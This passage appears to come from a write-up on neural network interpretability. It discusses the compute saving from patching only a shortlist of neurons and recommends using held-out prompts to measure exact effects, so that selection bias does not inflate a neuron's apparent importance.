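The whole sequence takes about as much compute as 385 forward passes for one prompt pair, around 1% of what patching every neuron would take. The saving is smaller over many pairs if the shortlist changes between pairs. In that case, the researcher can choose a single shortlist using one set of prompts and measure the exact effects on another, so that neurons don't look important merely because their estimates happened to be high on the prompts used to select them.
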